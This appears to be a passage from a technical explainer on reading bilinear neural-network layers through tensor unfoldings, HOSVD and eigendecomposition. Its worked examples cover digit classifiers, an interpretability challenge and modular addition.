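The multilinear rank of the tensor is the list of the ranks of its three unfoldings. These ranks can differ, unlike the row and column ranks of a matrix, which are always equal. For example, the symmetrised tensor of the single product x₁x₂ has multilinear rank (1, 2, 2), because the product has one output but depends on two input directions.

None of these ranks can exceed the CP rank. If the tensor is a sum of R outer products, every column of an unfolding is a combination of the same R vectors, so the unfolding has rank at most R. This bound is useful because the multilinear rank can be found with ordinary matrix computations, while no efficient general method is known for finding the CP rank. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that the problem is NP-hard. The example network has multilinear rank (2, 2, 2), so its CP rank is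 at least 2. Its two hidden units give a decomposition into two outer products, so the CP rank is exactly 2.

The two kinds of rank can differ. De Lathauwer and colleagues gave a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor that computes y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁² when used as a bilinear layer. It has the same multilinear rank as the example network, (2, 2, 2), but its CP rank is 3.

The same layer also illustrates why low CP rank is an awkward target for approximation. For any small number ε,

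(1/ε)(x₁ + εx₂)² − (1/ε)x₁² = 2x₁x₂ + εx₂².

Weighted sums of the squares of x₁ + εx₂ and x₁ can therefore approximate both outputs as closely as we like. They never match the first output exactly, and the weights 1/ε grow without limit as the error shrinks. So there is no best approximation with two outer products, because a closer one always exists. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* points out that this failure is not limited to rare special cases.

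Symmetrising can raise the tensor's CP rank above the number of hidden units. The layer above needs only two hidden units, x₁·2x₂ and x₁·x₁, but its symmetrised tensor has CP rank 3. Symmetrising splits each hidden unit into two outer products, l with r and r with l, that share one output vector. The output unfolding of the symmetrised tensor therefore has rank no greater than the number of hidden units, and the input unfolding has rank at most twice that number. In the example, the output unfolding has rank 2, so no layer with a single hidden unit could compute the same function.

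### Higher-order SVD

The higher-order SVD (HOSVD) combines the results of all the unfoldings. Let the columns of U be the left singular vectors of the output unfolding and the columns of V those of the input unfolding. Then

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₐ Σ_b Σ_c Sₐ_bc Uᵢₐ Vⱼ_b Vₖ_c.

V appears twice because the two input unfoldings are identical. The core tensor S is T expressed in the new coordinates, and each entry gives the weight of a pair of input directions for an output direction. Contracting T with U and two copies of V gives S.

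De Lathauwer and colleagues introduced this form and proved that every tensor has one. They also proved that the slices of S along any mode are perpendicular, and that their Frobenius norms are the singular values of that mode's unfolding. For every mode, the squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries of T. In the example this sum is 2.5, from 2 + 0.5 for the outputs and 1.25 + 1.25 for the inputs.

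An ordinary SVD has a diagonal core, so each left vector pairs with exactly one right vector. The core S of a tensor usually has nonzero off-diagonal entries, because rotations have too few free parameters to remove them all. A 3 × 3 × 3 tensor has 27 entries, but three rotations and three diagonal entries provide only 12 adjustable numbers. If S were diagonal, the layer would be easy to read, since each output direction would depend on the square of a single input direction.

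The network has more than one valid HOSVD because the example's input unfolding has equal singular values. With the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the core represents the output as the product x₁x₂. With directions proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), it represents the same output as a difference of two squares, which is how the hidden units compute it. Both cores satisfy all the HOSVD conditions, so the decomposition gives no basis for choosing between them.

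The truncated HOSVD simplifies a tensor by keeping the strongest few directions in each mode and dropping the rest. Its squared error is at most the sum of the squares of all the dropped singular values. Finding the best approximation with the same number of directions is NP-hard, but the squared error of the truncated HOSVD is at most N times the smallest possible, where N is the order of the tensor (3 for the interaction tensor). Fahrbach and Ghadiri trace this guarantee to the paper by De Lathauwer and colleagues. Some works, such as *Scaling and Scalability* (2021), state it for the error itself instead of its square, which makes the factor √3.

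Fahrbach and Ghadiri proved that nobody can improve on the factor of 3, by constructing a tensor that comes arbitrarily close to it. Read as a bilinear layer, their tensor computes

y₁ = √(1 + ε)·x₁², y₂ = x₃², y₃ = 2x₂x₃,

where ε is a small positive number. In every mode, direction 3 has the singular value √2, direction 1 has √(1 + ε), and direction 2 has 1. Keeping two directions per mode means dropping direction 2 everywhere. This removes the output y₂, and it also removes y₃, which needs the input x₂. Only y₁ survives, and the squared error is 3. Dropping direction 1 instead would lose only y₁, for a squared error of 1 + ε. The HOSVD goes wrong because it ranks the directions of each mode separately. Direction 3 ranks highest, yet every interaction it takes part in also involves direction 2.

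Layers for which the truncated HOSVD is this far from the best approximation may be rare. In their own 3 × 3 × 3 example, De Lathauwer and colleagues found an error of 1.0880 for the truncated HOSVD and 1.0848 for the best approximation, a difference of about 0.3 per cent. A common refinement starts from the HOSVD and improves one mode at a time, but Fahrbach and Ghadiri built another tensor on which it doesn't reduce the error, so the factor remains just as large.

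Truncating only the output mode, as Pearce and colleagues do, avoids the problem. They call their method HOSVD too, but it is an ordinary SVD of one unfolding, so by the Eckart–Young theorem its first k terms are the best possible approximation with k output directions.

### Computing the directions without storing T

The output unfolding of a wide layer is as large as T itself, about 275 GB at width 4,096. The much smaller Gram matrix, T₍₁₎T₍₁₎ᵀ, is enough to find the unfolding's left singular vectors. Its eigenvectors are those singular vectors, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Its entry in row i and column i′ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the slices Tᵢ and Tᵢ′.

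This sum follows directly from the weights. Hidden unit h contributes the symmetric matrix ½(lₕrₕᵀ + rₕlₕᵀ) to each slice, multiplied by Dᵢₕ. For two hidden units h and g, the products of matching entries in their matrices add up to

Gₕ_g = ½[(lₕ·l_g)(rₕ·r_g) + (lₕ·r_g)(rₕ·l_g)].

In matrix form,

G = ½[(LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ) + (LRᵀ) ⊙ (RLᵀ)], T₍₁₎T₍₁₎ᵀ = D G Dᵀ.

In the example, L = R and LLᵀ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. All four products inside the brackets are equal to this matrix, so G = [[4, 0], [0, 4]]. Multiplying by D on both sides gives

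D G Dᵀ = [[1/2, 0], [0, 2]].

The square roots of the diagonal entries are 0.707 and 1.414, which match the singular values found from the unfolding.

At width 4,096 with four times as many hidden units, G has 268 million entries and occupies 1.1 GB, and the Gram matrix is smaller still. Computing the Gram matrix from G takes roughly 300 times fewer multiplications than building T first. Once an output direction uₐ is known, its interaction matrix can be computed without building T, by symmetrising Lᵀ diag(Dᵀuₐ) R and dividing by σₐ.

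A similar formula covers the input unfolding. With C = DᵀD,

T₍₂₎T₍₂₎ᵀ = ¼[Lᵀ(C ⊙ RRᵀ)L + Lᵀ(C ⊙ RLᵀ)R + Rᵀ(C ⊙ LRᵀ)L + Rᵀ(C ⊙ LLᵀ)R].

In the example each of the four terms is 1.25 times the identity matrix, and so is their average.

The shortcut through the Gram matrix loses some precision. De Lathauwer and colleagues recommend taking the SVD of the unfolding itself when the singular values differ greatly in size. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are the squares of the singular values, so a singular value a thousand times smaller than the largest gives an eigenvalue a million times smaller, which may be lost to rounding error. This matters little for finding the strongest directions, but it can make a count of the rank wrong.

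### The output directions of a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues applied the output unfolding to their handwritten-digit classifier. The classifier has ten outputs, so there are at most ten output singular vectors. Each one assigns a positive or negative number to every digit, and its interaction matrix describes what in the image raises the scores of the digits with positive numbers and lowers the scores of those with negative numbers.

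The strongest direction separates 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, especially 5. The second also distinguishes horizontal from vertical lines, but mostly in the top half of the image, so it divides the digits by the orientation of their top stroke. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so only the division into two groups is meaningful.

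These are features that several digits share, and a person looking at one digit at a time would have to compare ten separate analyses to notice them. The later directions were less clear. A single digit, such as 5 or 6, dominated some of them, and the weaker ones picked out parts of digits that seemed meaningful but were hard to describe. Pearce and colleagues concluded that, for this dataset, the method was not much easier to interpret than working digit by digit.

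That verdict rests on looking at pictures from one model, without a numerical measure of how interpretable each direction is. It is still what one would expect, because each direction after the first must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the features that distinguish digits need not be perpendicular to each other. Unfolding also offers little gain with only ten classes, since a person can inspect all ten interaction matrices.

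### When no output directions are known

Pearce and colleagues expect unfolding to become more useful, but also to require more computation, as the number of classes grows. Going through the vocabulary of their story model token by token would require 4,096 interaction matrices. But the layer's output has only 512 dimensions, so an SVD of the unfolding from input pairs to tokens has at most 512 non-zero terms. If a few of those terms account for most of the total, there is even less to examine.

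When meaningful output directions are already known, contraction is usually the better choice. As Pearce and colleagues pointed out in their first paper, the direction that raises the score for the digit 3 has a known meaning before anyone analyses the weights, whereas a singular vector has to be interpreted.

Unfolding is most useful in the middle of a deep network. Later layers transform a middle layer's output before it affects any prediction, so the directions for digits or tokens may not be the right ones to examine there. The output unfolding provides a first set of output directions to examine without the dataset that a sparse autoencoder needs. It also gives the number of independent quadratic functions that the layer computes.

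## How is the computation behind one output read?

When a meaningful output direction is known, contracting T with it gives a single interaction matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are input patterns, and the output along that direction is the sum of the input's squared dot products with these patterns, weighted by the eigenvalues.

### From an output direction to a sum of squares

Contracting T with an output direction u adds up the slices of T, with the entries of u as weights:

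Q = Σₘ uₘTₘ.

The output along u is then xᵀQx. If u has a 1 for one output and zeros elsewhere, Q is that output's slice. If u also has a −1 for another output, Q describes the difference between the two, which helps explain, for example, why a classifier prefers a 4 to a 9. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition* that the method works for any output direction, because a sum of symmetric matrices is symmetric.

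Q on its own is still hard to read. In a classifier whose bilinear layer has 512 inputs, Q has 131,328 distinct weights, nearly all of them for pairs of different inputs. The eigendecomposition gets rid of these pairs by describing x in other coordinates. Because Q is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length one, each satisfying Qvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. Any input is a combination of them, x = Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ, where cᵢ = vᵢ·x. Substituting this into the output gives

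xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ vᵢᵀQvⱼ = Σᵢ Σⱼ λⱼcᵢcⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ).

The dot product vᵢ·vⱼ is 0 for two different eigenvectors and 1 for an eigenvector with itself. Every cross term therefore vanishes, leaving

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

The first output of the example network, y₁ = x₁x₂, has the interaction matrix [[0, 1/2], [1/2, 0]]. Its eigenvalues are the solutions of λ² − ¼ = 0, which are +½ and −½. For λ = ½, the equation Qv = ½v requires the two entries of v to be equal, and for λ = −½ it requires them to be opposite. Scaling both vectors to length one gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

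x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

Up to scale, these are the two squares that the network's hidden units compute.

The second output, x₁² + x₂², has the identity matrix as its slice. Both eigenvalues are 1, so the eigenvectors are not unique, as with singular vectors that share a singular value.

### When a term is large

Pearce and colleagues call λᵢ(vᵢ·x)² the activation of the eigenvector vᵢ. Replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ changes the sign of the dot product but not its square, so the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. In their first paper, Pearce and colleagues picked the sign that made the positive part of each picture look like the images with the highest activations. The eigenvalue's sign is fixed. A term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it.

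The square also means that a term responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. For example, if v = (1, −1)/√2 and each input is 0 or 1, the squared match is ½ for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is half the XOR function ("one or the other, but not both"). An eigenvector of an image classifier behaves similarly. Its picture has positive and negative regions, and ink in either region alone gives a large activation, while ink in both cancels out.

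One eigenvector can therefore stand for two different patterns. Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative regions matched 1s with different slants. Both slants are evidence for a 1, so the classifier loses nothing by combining them, but a person who labelled the eigenvector after only one region would miss half of what it detects.

### Strokes in digits and edges in clothing

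The main experiments used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a single bilinear layer (512 inputs and 512 hidden units) between the embedding E and the unembedding. For each class, they contracted T with that class's row of the unembedding, then computed the eigenvectors of the resulting Q. Since v·(Ep) = (Eᵀv)·p for any image p, each eigenvector v can be shown as a picture, Eᵀv, with one weight per pixel.

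Each class has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, each at a slightly different position, and the next two detect the bottom part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to describe, but they mostly detect signs that the image is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 would have its horizontal stroke. The negative eigenvectors matter just as much as the positive ones, since the strongest negative eigenvalue for 5 is −0.18 and the strongest positive one is 0.14. For the digit 4, the strongest negative eigenvector marks a region where added ink would most likely turn the 4 into a 9.

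The second positive eigenvector for the digit 6 resembles the whole digit rather than a single stroke. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) also reports whole-digit patterns in a three-layer classifier of photographed house numbers.

The Fashion-MNIST eigenvectors mostly detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. An edge detector has a positive region on one side of the edge and a negative region on the other, which cancel out when both sides are fabric or both are empty background. Fabric on only one side gives a large activation, whichever side it is on, because squaring removes the sign.

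Eigenvectors can also explain individual predictions, because their terms for an image add up exactly to its score. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive terms for 5, 6 and 8 were about equally large, but the negative terms for 5 were by far the weakest, so the network chose 5. Another image, a 2 that looked rather like a 7, activated the strongest eigenvector for 7 more than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to curvier strokes. The network misclassified it as a 7, and the negative terms contributed little to that mistake.

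Looking at a single eigenvector can be misleading for the same reason. In the first paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expected the top negative eigenvector to cancel out that activation, because it detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 does not. They did not measure the cancellation for those images.

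Eigenvectors, like singular vectors, must be perpendicular to each other. When two useful patterns for the same digit overlap, the eigendecomposition may split one among several eigenvectors, or return eigenvectors that make sense only in combination. Pearce and colleagues expected this problem to be worse when many eigenvalues are large.

### How many eigenvectors the classifier needs

Dropping the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, in absolute value, gives the best approximation to Q for the number of terms kept. That does not guarantee good predictions, because the error in Q does not depend on how often real images match each pattern. Pearce and colleagues also ranked eigenvectors by their average activation on the data, which favours eigenvectors that look like more complete digits. The top eigenvector in that ranking often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

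Truncation can be tested directly by removing terms and measuring the accuracy. In a classifier of width 300, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit, positive and negative together, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduced the number of squares the network computed from 3,000 to 100. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as more terms were kept.

The later paper repeated the test on classifiers with widths from 30 to 1,000, with five training runs for each. The first few eigenvectors had a similar effect on accuracy at every width. Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowers accuracy by 0.01%, which would be one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000. The accompanying plot's axis is labelled only down to 0.1%, so the plot does not confirm a drop that small. The earlier result, a drop of less than one percentage point with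 ten eigenvectors, is safer to rely on.

Truncation shows that the remaining terms are enough to classify ordinary test images. It does not test whether those terms do what their pictures suggest, because the result does not depend on how anyone interprets the pictures. Accuracy also depends only on which score is highest, so the truncated network's scores may differ considerably from the original ones.

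A truncation test can also succeed for a trivial reason. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a bilinear network to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its convolutional layers have no matrix D, so each output channel is a single product (l·x)(r·x). The symmetric matrix of such a product has at most two non-zero eigenvalues,

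λ = ½(l·r ± |l||r|),

with eigenvectors in the directions l/|l| + r/|r| and l/|l| − r/|r|. When Oozeer and colleagues kept two eigenvectors per channel, the agent performed as well as before, but keeping two removes nothing. The informative case was keeping one, after which the agent still solved the maze but took some wrong turns. Oozeer and colleagues themselves noted that this shows only that the positive and negative eigenvectors have to work together.

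Their test on the last fully connected layer is more informative. The output directions in that layer were the agent's actions, and each action had many sizeable eigenvalues. The agent still solved nearly every maze when the researchers kept only the top eigenvector for each action. However, solving mazes is a forgiving measure, since the agent could also do it, in more steps, after they removed the entire last convolutional layer.

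### Do separate training runs agree?

Two networks with the same architecture start from different random weights and end training with different weights. If their eigenvectors also differed completely, we would learn little about any other network from one network's eigenvectors.

Pearce and colleagues measured agreement by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. For networks of equal width, the top eigenvectors from different runs had a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, and wider networks generally agreed more. They compared eigenvectors of the same rank, first with first and second with second, so the networks agreed on the order of the patterns as well as their content. In the first paper, they instead searched each network for the best match and found similarities of about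 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors of each digit. Between networks of width 30 and networks of width 300, the best matches for the top eigenvectors had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although the pictures still looked alike.

A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and 0.9 to 26 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so the agreement is much closer than chance would produce. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because all digits are smooth shapes near the centre of the image. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between eigenvectors of unrelated digits.

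Near-ties between eigenvalues can also make two networks look more different than they are, and comparing whole subspaces avoids this problem. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the subspace of inputs was stable but the individual directions were not in a related model, which learns to describe a language model's activations with quadratic functions.

### Input noise and weight decay

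The pictures also depend on how the network was trained, even when the accuracy hardly changes. Pearce and colleagues studied two kinds of regularisation in detail. Input noise adds random numbers to every pixel of each training image. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

To measure the effects, Pearce and colleagues needed a count that ignores tiny values. For a list of numbers aᵢ they used

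(Σᵢ |aᵢ|)² / Σᵢ aᵢ².

For n equal numbers this gives n, and for the list 1, 0.1, 0.1 it gives 1.41, because the two small entries barely count. It estimates how many eigenvectors matter when applied to the eigenvalues, and how many pixels an eigenvector uses when applied to the eigenvector's picture.

| | Pixels per eigenvector | Number of important eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| More input noise | Fewer | More |
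| More weight decay | Little change | Fewer |

The main text of the same paper says that noise lowers the rank of the interaction matrices, but these measurements, which varied noise and weight decay separately, suggest that noise raises it. Pearce and colleagues interpret them to mean that noise makes each eigenvector more specialised, so the network needs more eigenvectors. Weight decay makes a network easier to analyse because it pushes the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues towards zero.

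Input noise also removed the large weights at the edges of the image that appear in unregularised networks. A short calculation suggests that training with noise penalises these weights. If an eigenvector's picture is w and the noise on each pixel has variance s², the noise adds a random number with variance s²|w|² to the match w·p. A weight on an edge pixel increases this variance for every training image but helps only with the few images that have ink there.

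Moderate noise raised the classifier's test accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%, but accuracy fell to 97.2% at the highest noise level, where the digits were heavily distorted but still recognisable. The eigenvectors looked more like digits as the noise increased, so the most accurate network did not produce the clearest pictures. In the first paper, noise between the layers raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, and adding weight decay brought it back to where it had started. However, the eigenvectors of the network with both kinds of regularisation were far easier to recognise than those of the network with neither. Many different sets of weights can classify digits equally well, and a clear picture shows the set that training happened to find.

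Other methods were less useful. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no visible difference, and the networks still overfitted. Blurring or rotating the training images made the pictures smoother but left the suspicious patches near the edges. Shifting the images by up to seven pixels produced several copies of the same pattern at different positions, each with its own eigenvector, which raised the rank.

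### Changing predictions with a mask

If the eigenvectors describe what the classifier responds to, we should be able to use them to predict how changing an image affects the result. Pearce and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed pattern, called a mask, to the test images to make the network classify them as a particular digit. They computed the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the network.

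Using the picture of one digit's eigenvector as a mask may also raise the scores of other digits, because eigenvectors of different digits come from different matrices and need not be perpendicular. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) belongs to one digit and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) to another. Adding v₁ to an input raises its dot product with v₁ by 1 and with v₂ by 0.6, so the scores of both digits may rise.

The pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to matrices that need not be square, solves this. Let the rows of V be the chosen eigenvectors, none of which is a linear combination of the others. The pseudoinverse V⁺ then satisfies VV⁺ = I, so column i of V⁺ has a dot product of 1 with vᵢ and 0 with every other chosen eigenvector. In the example, the first column is (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with v₁ and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with v₂. Pearce and colleagues applied this to the top ten positive eigenvectors.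 The eigenvector for a 3 looks like a 3, but its mask does not, because most of the mask serves to cancel overlaps with the other eigenvectors.

Adding c times the mask for vᵢ to an image p changes that eigenvector's term by

λᵢ(vᵢ·p + c)² − λᵢ(vᵢ·p)² = λᵢ(c² + 2c(vᵢ·p)).

For a positive eigenvalue, the part with c² always raises the score. The other part lowers it if c and vᵢ·p have opposite signs, so a weak mask can lower the score on some images when it was meant to raise it. A strong enough mask always raises the score. The construction does not prevent eigenvectors outside the chosen set from responding to the mask too.

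As a control, Pearce and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each mask. They used a network trained with input noise, which should make it more resistant to the masks, and averaged the results over masks from the top three eigenvectors. The real masks lowered accuracy considerably more than the shuffled ones and made the network output the intended digit more often.

The researchers changed the input in a direction computed from the weights and the predictions moved as expected, which is a kind of causal evidence that truncation can't provide. The control could have been stricter, because a shuffled mask looks like static, which this network had learned to ignore during training. Some of the difference between real and shuffled masks may therefore come from the smoothness of the real ones, though smoothness alone would not explain why the errors favoured the intended digit. Because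 the masks were artificial, their success also doesn't show how much the same eigenvector contributes to recognising an ordinary 3.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained without noise, restricting the mask to pixels near the border that have ink in fewer than 1% of images. The masks again did more damage than shuffled ones. The eigenvectors had already shown where this network was overfitting, and Pearce and colleagues noted that a person could look at the eigenvectors and draw such a mask by hand.

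## Can the tensor recover a known algorithm?

Two tasks let us check the tensor against a known answer. In the first, an image classifier's labels depend on a hidden picture, which the eigenvectors should show. The second is addition modulo p, where the correct outputs form a simple table, so we can work out by hand what the tensor and its singular values should be. A digit classifier's eigenvectors can't be checked this way, because nobody can say in advance which strokes a good classifier should look for.

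### A classifier with a hidden target

*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a puzzle that Casper set other researchers in February 2023. He had trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images with his own labels, and he asked for pseudocode for the labelling function. According to Pearce and colleagues, the function labels an image True if it has a high cosine similarity to either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's complement, in which every grey value g becomes 1 − g, and False otherwise.

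*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) presented a confirmed solution that the pair had begun at a hackathon. Heimersheim later added interventions on the network and causal scrubbing, a test that swaps activations between inputs the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the output is preserved. According to Pearce and colleagues, the solution combined several methods and relied on the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

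Pearce and colleagues could not decompose Casper's network because it is not bilinear, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the output direction "True minus False". They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or near zero. The picture of the large eigenvalue's eigenvector showed the target.

A single eigenvector is what a squared similarity should give. If the score is (v·x)² for some picture v, multiplying out the square gives

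(v·x)² = Σⱼ Σₖ vⱼvₖ xⱼxₖ,

so the interaction matrix is Q = vvᵀ. Every row of Q is a multiple of v, which means that its rank is one. Multiplying Q by v gives |v|²v, and multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to v gives zero. Q therefore has one non-zero eigenvalue, |v|², and its eigenvector points along v.

A single vector v can detect both the target and its complement. Let t be the target, and let v be t with its mean grey value subtracted from every pixel. The entries of v add up to zero, so its dot product with any evenly grey image is zero. Therefore v·t = |v|², and the dot product of v with the complement is −|v|². Squaring these dot products gives the same value for both images.

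For example, with four pixels and t = (1, 1, 0, 0), v is (½, ½, −½, −½). The dot product with v is 1 for the target and −1 for its complement (0, 0, 1, 1), so both squares are 1. It is 0 for the image (1, 0, 1, 0), which matches each of them in half its pixels. Responding equally to opposite patterns made eigenvectors harder to label in the ordinary digit classifier, but this task requires it.

The bias supplies the threshold. A network that computed "True minus False" as λ(v·x)² alone, with λ positive, would never output False, because a square is never negative. With a constant −β added, the output is True only when (v·x)² is greater than β/λ. The trained network's bias did contribute negatively to this difference.

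A quadratic layer could also set a threshold on cosine similarity without any constant. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the image, so requiring a similarity to v of more than τ, in absolute value, means

(v·x)² − τ²|v|²|x|² > 0.

This has no constant term, but its interaction matrix has a negative eigenvalue for each of the 783 directions perpendicular to v. Pearce and colleagues report that networks learned quadratic regularities for this task in place of a bias, and that these did not generalise well.

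Two weaker eigenvectors in the network with biases sharpened the decision boundary around the training images. One was negative and seemed to penalise diagonal strokes. Both disappeared with stronger regularisation, and Pearce and colleagues report that the main eigenvector alone is enough for the task.

This is the clearest case in which an eigenvector matches a known answer, although the match is judged only by eye. Pearce and colleagues show the eigenvector next to the target but don't report how similar the two are or how accurate the eigenvector is on its own. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the labelling rule is close to a single square, the simplest function that a bilinear layer can compute.

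Their result is also not a second solution to Casper's puzzle, because they knew the answer, which was already public, and needed labelled images to train their own network. Someone with only Casper's convolutional network could use it to label images and train a bilinear copy on them. The copy might show the labelling function, but not how the original network computes it, and the challenge required both.

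### Modular addition as a table

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. With p = 5, for instance, 3 + 4 = 2. Researchers usually choose a prime p and treat the task as classification, with one logit for each of the p possible answers.

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, study a bilinear network that receives the two numbers as separate inputs. Each input is one-hot: the number a becomes the vector eₐ, with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. In the notation used so far, the network is

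y = D((Leₐ) ⊙ (Re_b)).

Multiplying L by eₐ picks out column a of L, and R works the same way for b. The logit for answer c is therefore

Σₕ D(c, h) L(h, a) R(h, b) = T(c, a, b),

with the indices in brackets for readability. Each entry of the tensor is one logit for one sum. Anyone who runs the network on all p² sums and writes down the logits has the whole tensor, so on this task the weights contain no hidden behaviour. The two inputs are different vectors, so there is no symmetrisation.

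The simplest correct tensor is the answer table itself, with T(c, a, b) = 1 if c is the sum of a and b, and 0 otherwise. Its singular values follow from counting:

- Row c of the output unfolding contains p ones, because p pairs of numbers have the sum c.
- Two different rows never have a 1 in the same column, because each pair has only one sum.

Multiplying the unfolding by its transpose therefore gives p times the identity matrix, so all p singular values equal √p. The input unfoldings give the same result because the row for a has exactly one 1 for each value of b, and rows for different values of a never have a 1 in the same column, since adding the same b gives different sums.

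Because the spectrum is flat, any p perpendicular unit vectors are valid singular vectors, including those that each represent a single answer. The unfolding shows that a layer needs at least p hidden units to produce this exact table, but not how it could do so.

### Numbers on a circle

The method that networks tend to learn for this task places the numbers on a circle. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and give the number a the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and passing a full turn takes care of the "modulo p". The logit for answer c is the cosine of the angle between a + b and c,

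cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c if p is prime. Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so there are only (p − 1)/2 different ones. A network can use several together, with strengths αₖ, and its logits are then

T(c, a, b) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

To find the singular values, multiply row c of the output unfolding by row c′ and add up the products over all a and b. As a and b vary, their sum takes every value exactly p times. Over a full set of p values, waves of different frequencies have a dot product of zero, and waves of the same frequency have the dot product (p/2) cos(ω(c − c′)). The entry of the Gram matrix is therefore

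(p²/2) Σₖ αₖ² cos(2πk(c − c′)/p).

Each cosine here splits into cos ωc cos ωc′ + sin ωc sin ωc′. Every frequency thus contributes two perpendicular directions, the waves cos ωc and sin ωc, each with squared length p/2. Both have the eigenvalue αₖ²p³/4, so each frequency gives a pair of equal singular values,

αₖ p√p / 2.

The input unfoldings have the same singular values, because a, b and c enter the cosine in the same way except for a sign.

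For p = 5, one frequency with α = 1 is enough. The correct answer has the logit 1, the two answers next to it have cos 72° = 0.309, and the other two have cos 144° = −0.809. Compared with the exact table:

| | Exact table | One frequency, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sums | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Logit of the correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Highest wrong logit | 0 | 0.309 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.691 |
| Singular values of each unfolding | 2.236, five times | 5.590, twice |

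Both networks give the correct output for every possible input, but one network's tensor has rank 5 in every mode and the other's has rank 2. Perfect accuracy on every input therefore doesn't determine the tensor.

The two tensors belong to the same family. Adding all (p − 1)/2 cosines, each with strength 1, gives (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −½ for every other one. If every αₖ is 2/p instead, the sum is the answer table minus 1/p, a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. The formula then gives singular values of √p, as expected. The exact table has a flat spectrum because every frequency in it is equally strong.

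### What the unfolding shows, and what a Fourier transform adds

If the strengths differ, the singular values come in separate pairs, and the number of pairs is the number of frequencies. The two singular vectors of a pair span the plane of the waves cos ωc and sin ωc. Plotting each answer c by its two coordinates in this plane spaces the p answers evenly around a circle. This would work even if someone had shuffled the numbers' labels, because the circle shows their cyclic order. The SVD can therefore find the structure of modular addition without assuming in advance that it involves waves.

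The singular value decomposition cannot determine a wave's phase, which is the point where the wave starts. The two singular values in a pair are equal, so cos(ωc + φ) and sin(ωc + φ) are valid singular vectors for any angle φ. The task makes the singular values equal because increasing a and c by the same amount leaves every correct sum correct, and this shift rotates the two vectors within the plane they span.

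The SVD can also mix frequencies of equal strength. Two such frequencies give four equal singular values, and a program may return any four perpendicular directions in the four-dimensional space that the corresponding singular vectors span. A singular vector may then be a sum of two different waves that resembles neither.

The discrete Fourier transform resolves this, because it fixes the waves in advance. It rewrites a list of p numbers as a combination of p complex waves, which correspond to the frequencies, their mirror images p − k, and a constant. Yarotsky and colleagues show that the answer table becomes diagonal if we transform both inputs and the output. Writing âₗ, b̂ₗ and ŷₗ for the amounts of wave l in the three vectors, the table is

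ŷₗ = √p âₗ b̂ₗ.

Each wave in the output depends only on the same wave in the two inputs, because a complex wave's value at a + b is the product of its values at a and b. The factor √p comes from scaling the waves to length one.

For a network with strengths αₖ, the diagonal entries are still the singular values αₖp√p/2, but each now has a frequency attached, so equal values can be told apart. Nonzero entries off the diagonal would show where a trained network departs from the circle method. This approach requires knowing or guessing that the task has a cyclic symmetry, and no such guess is available for most of what a language model does.

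### Three hidden units for each frequency

One frequency gives every unfolding a rank of 2, which might suggest that two hidden units can compute it. With real weights it takes three. The layer has to produce

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb,

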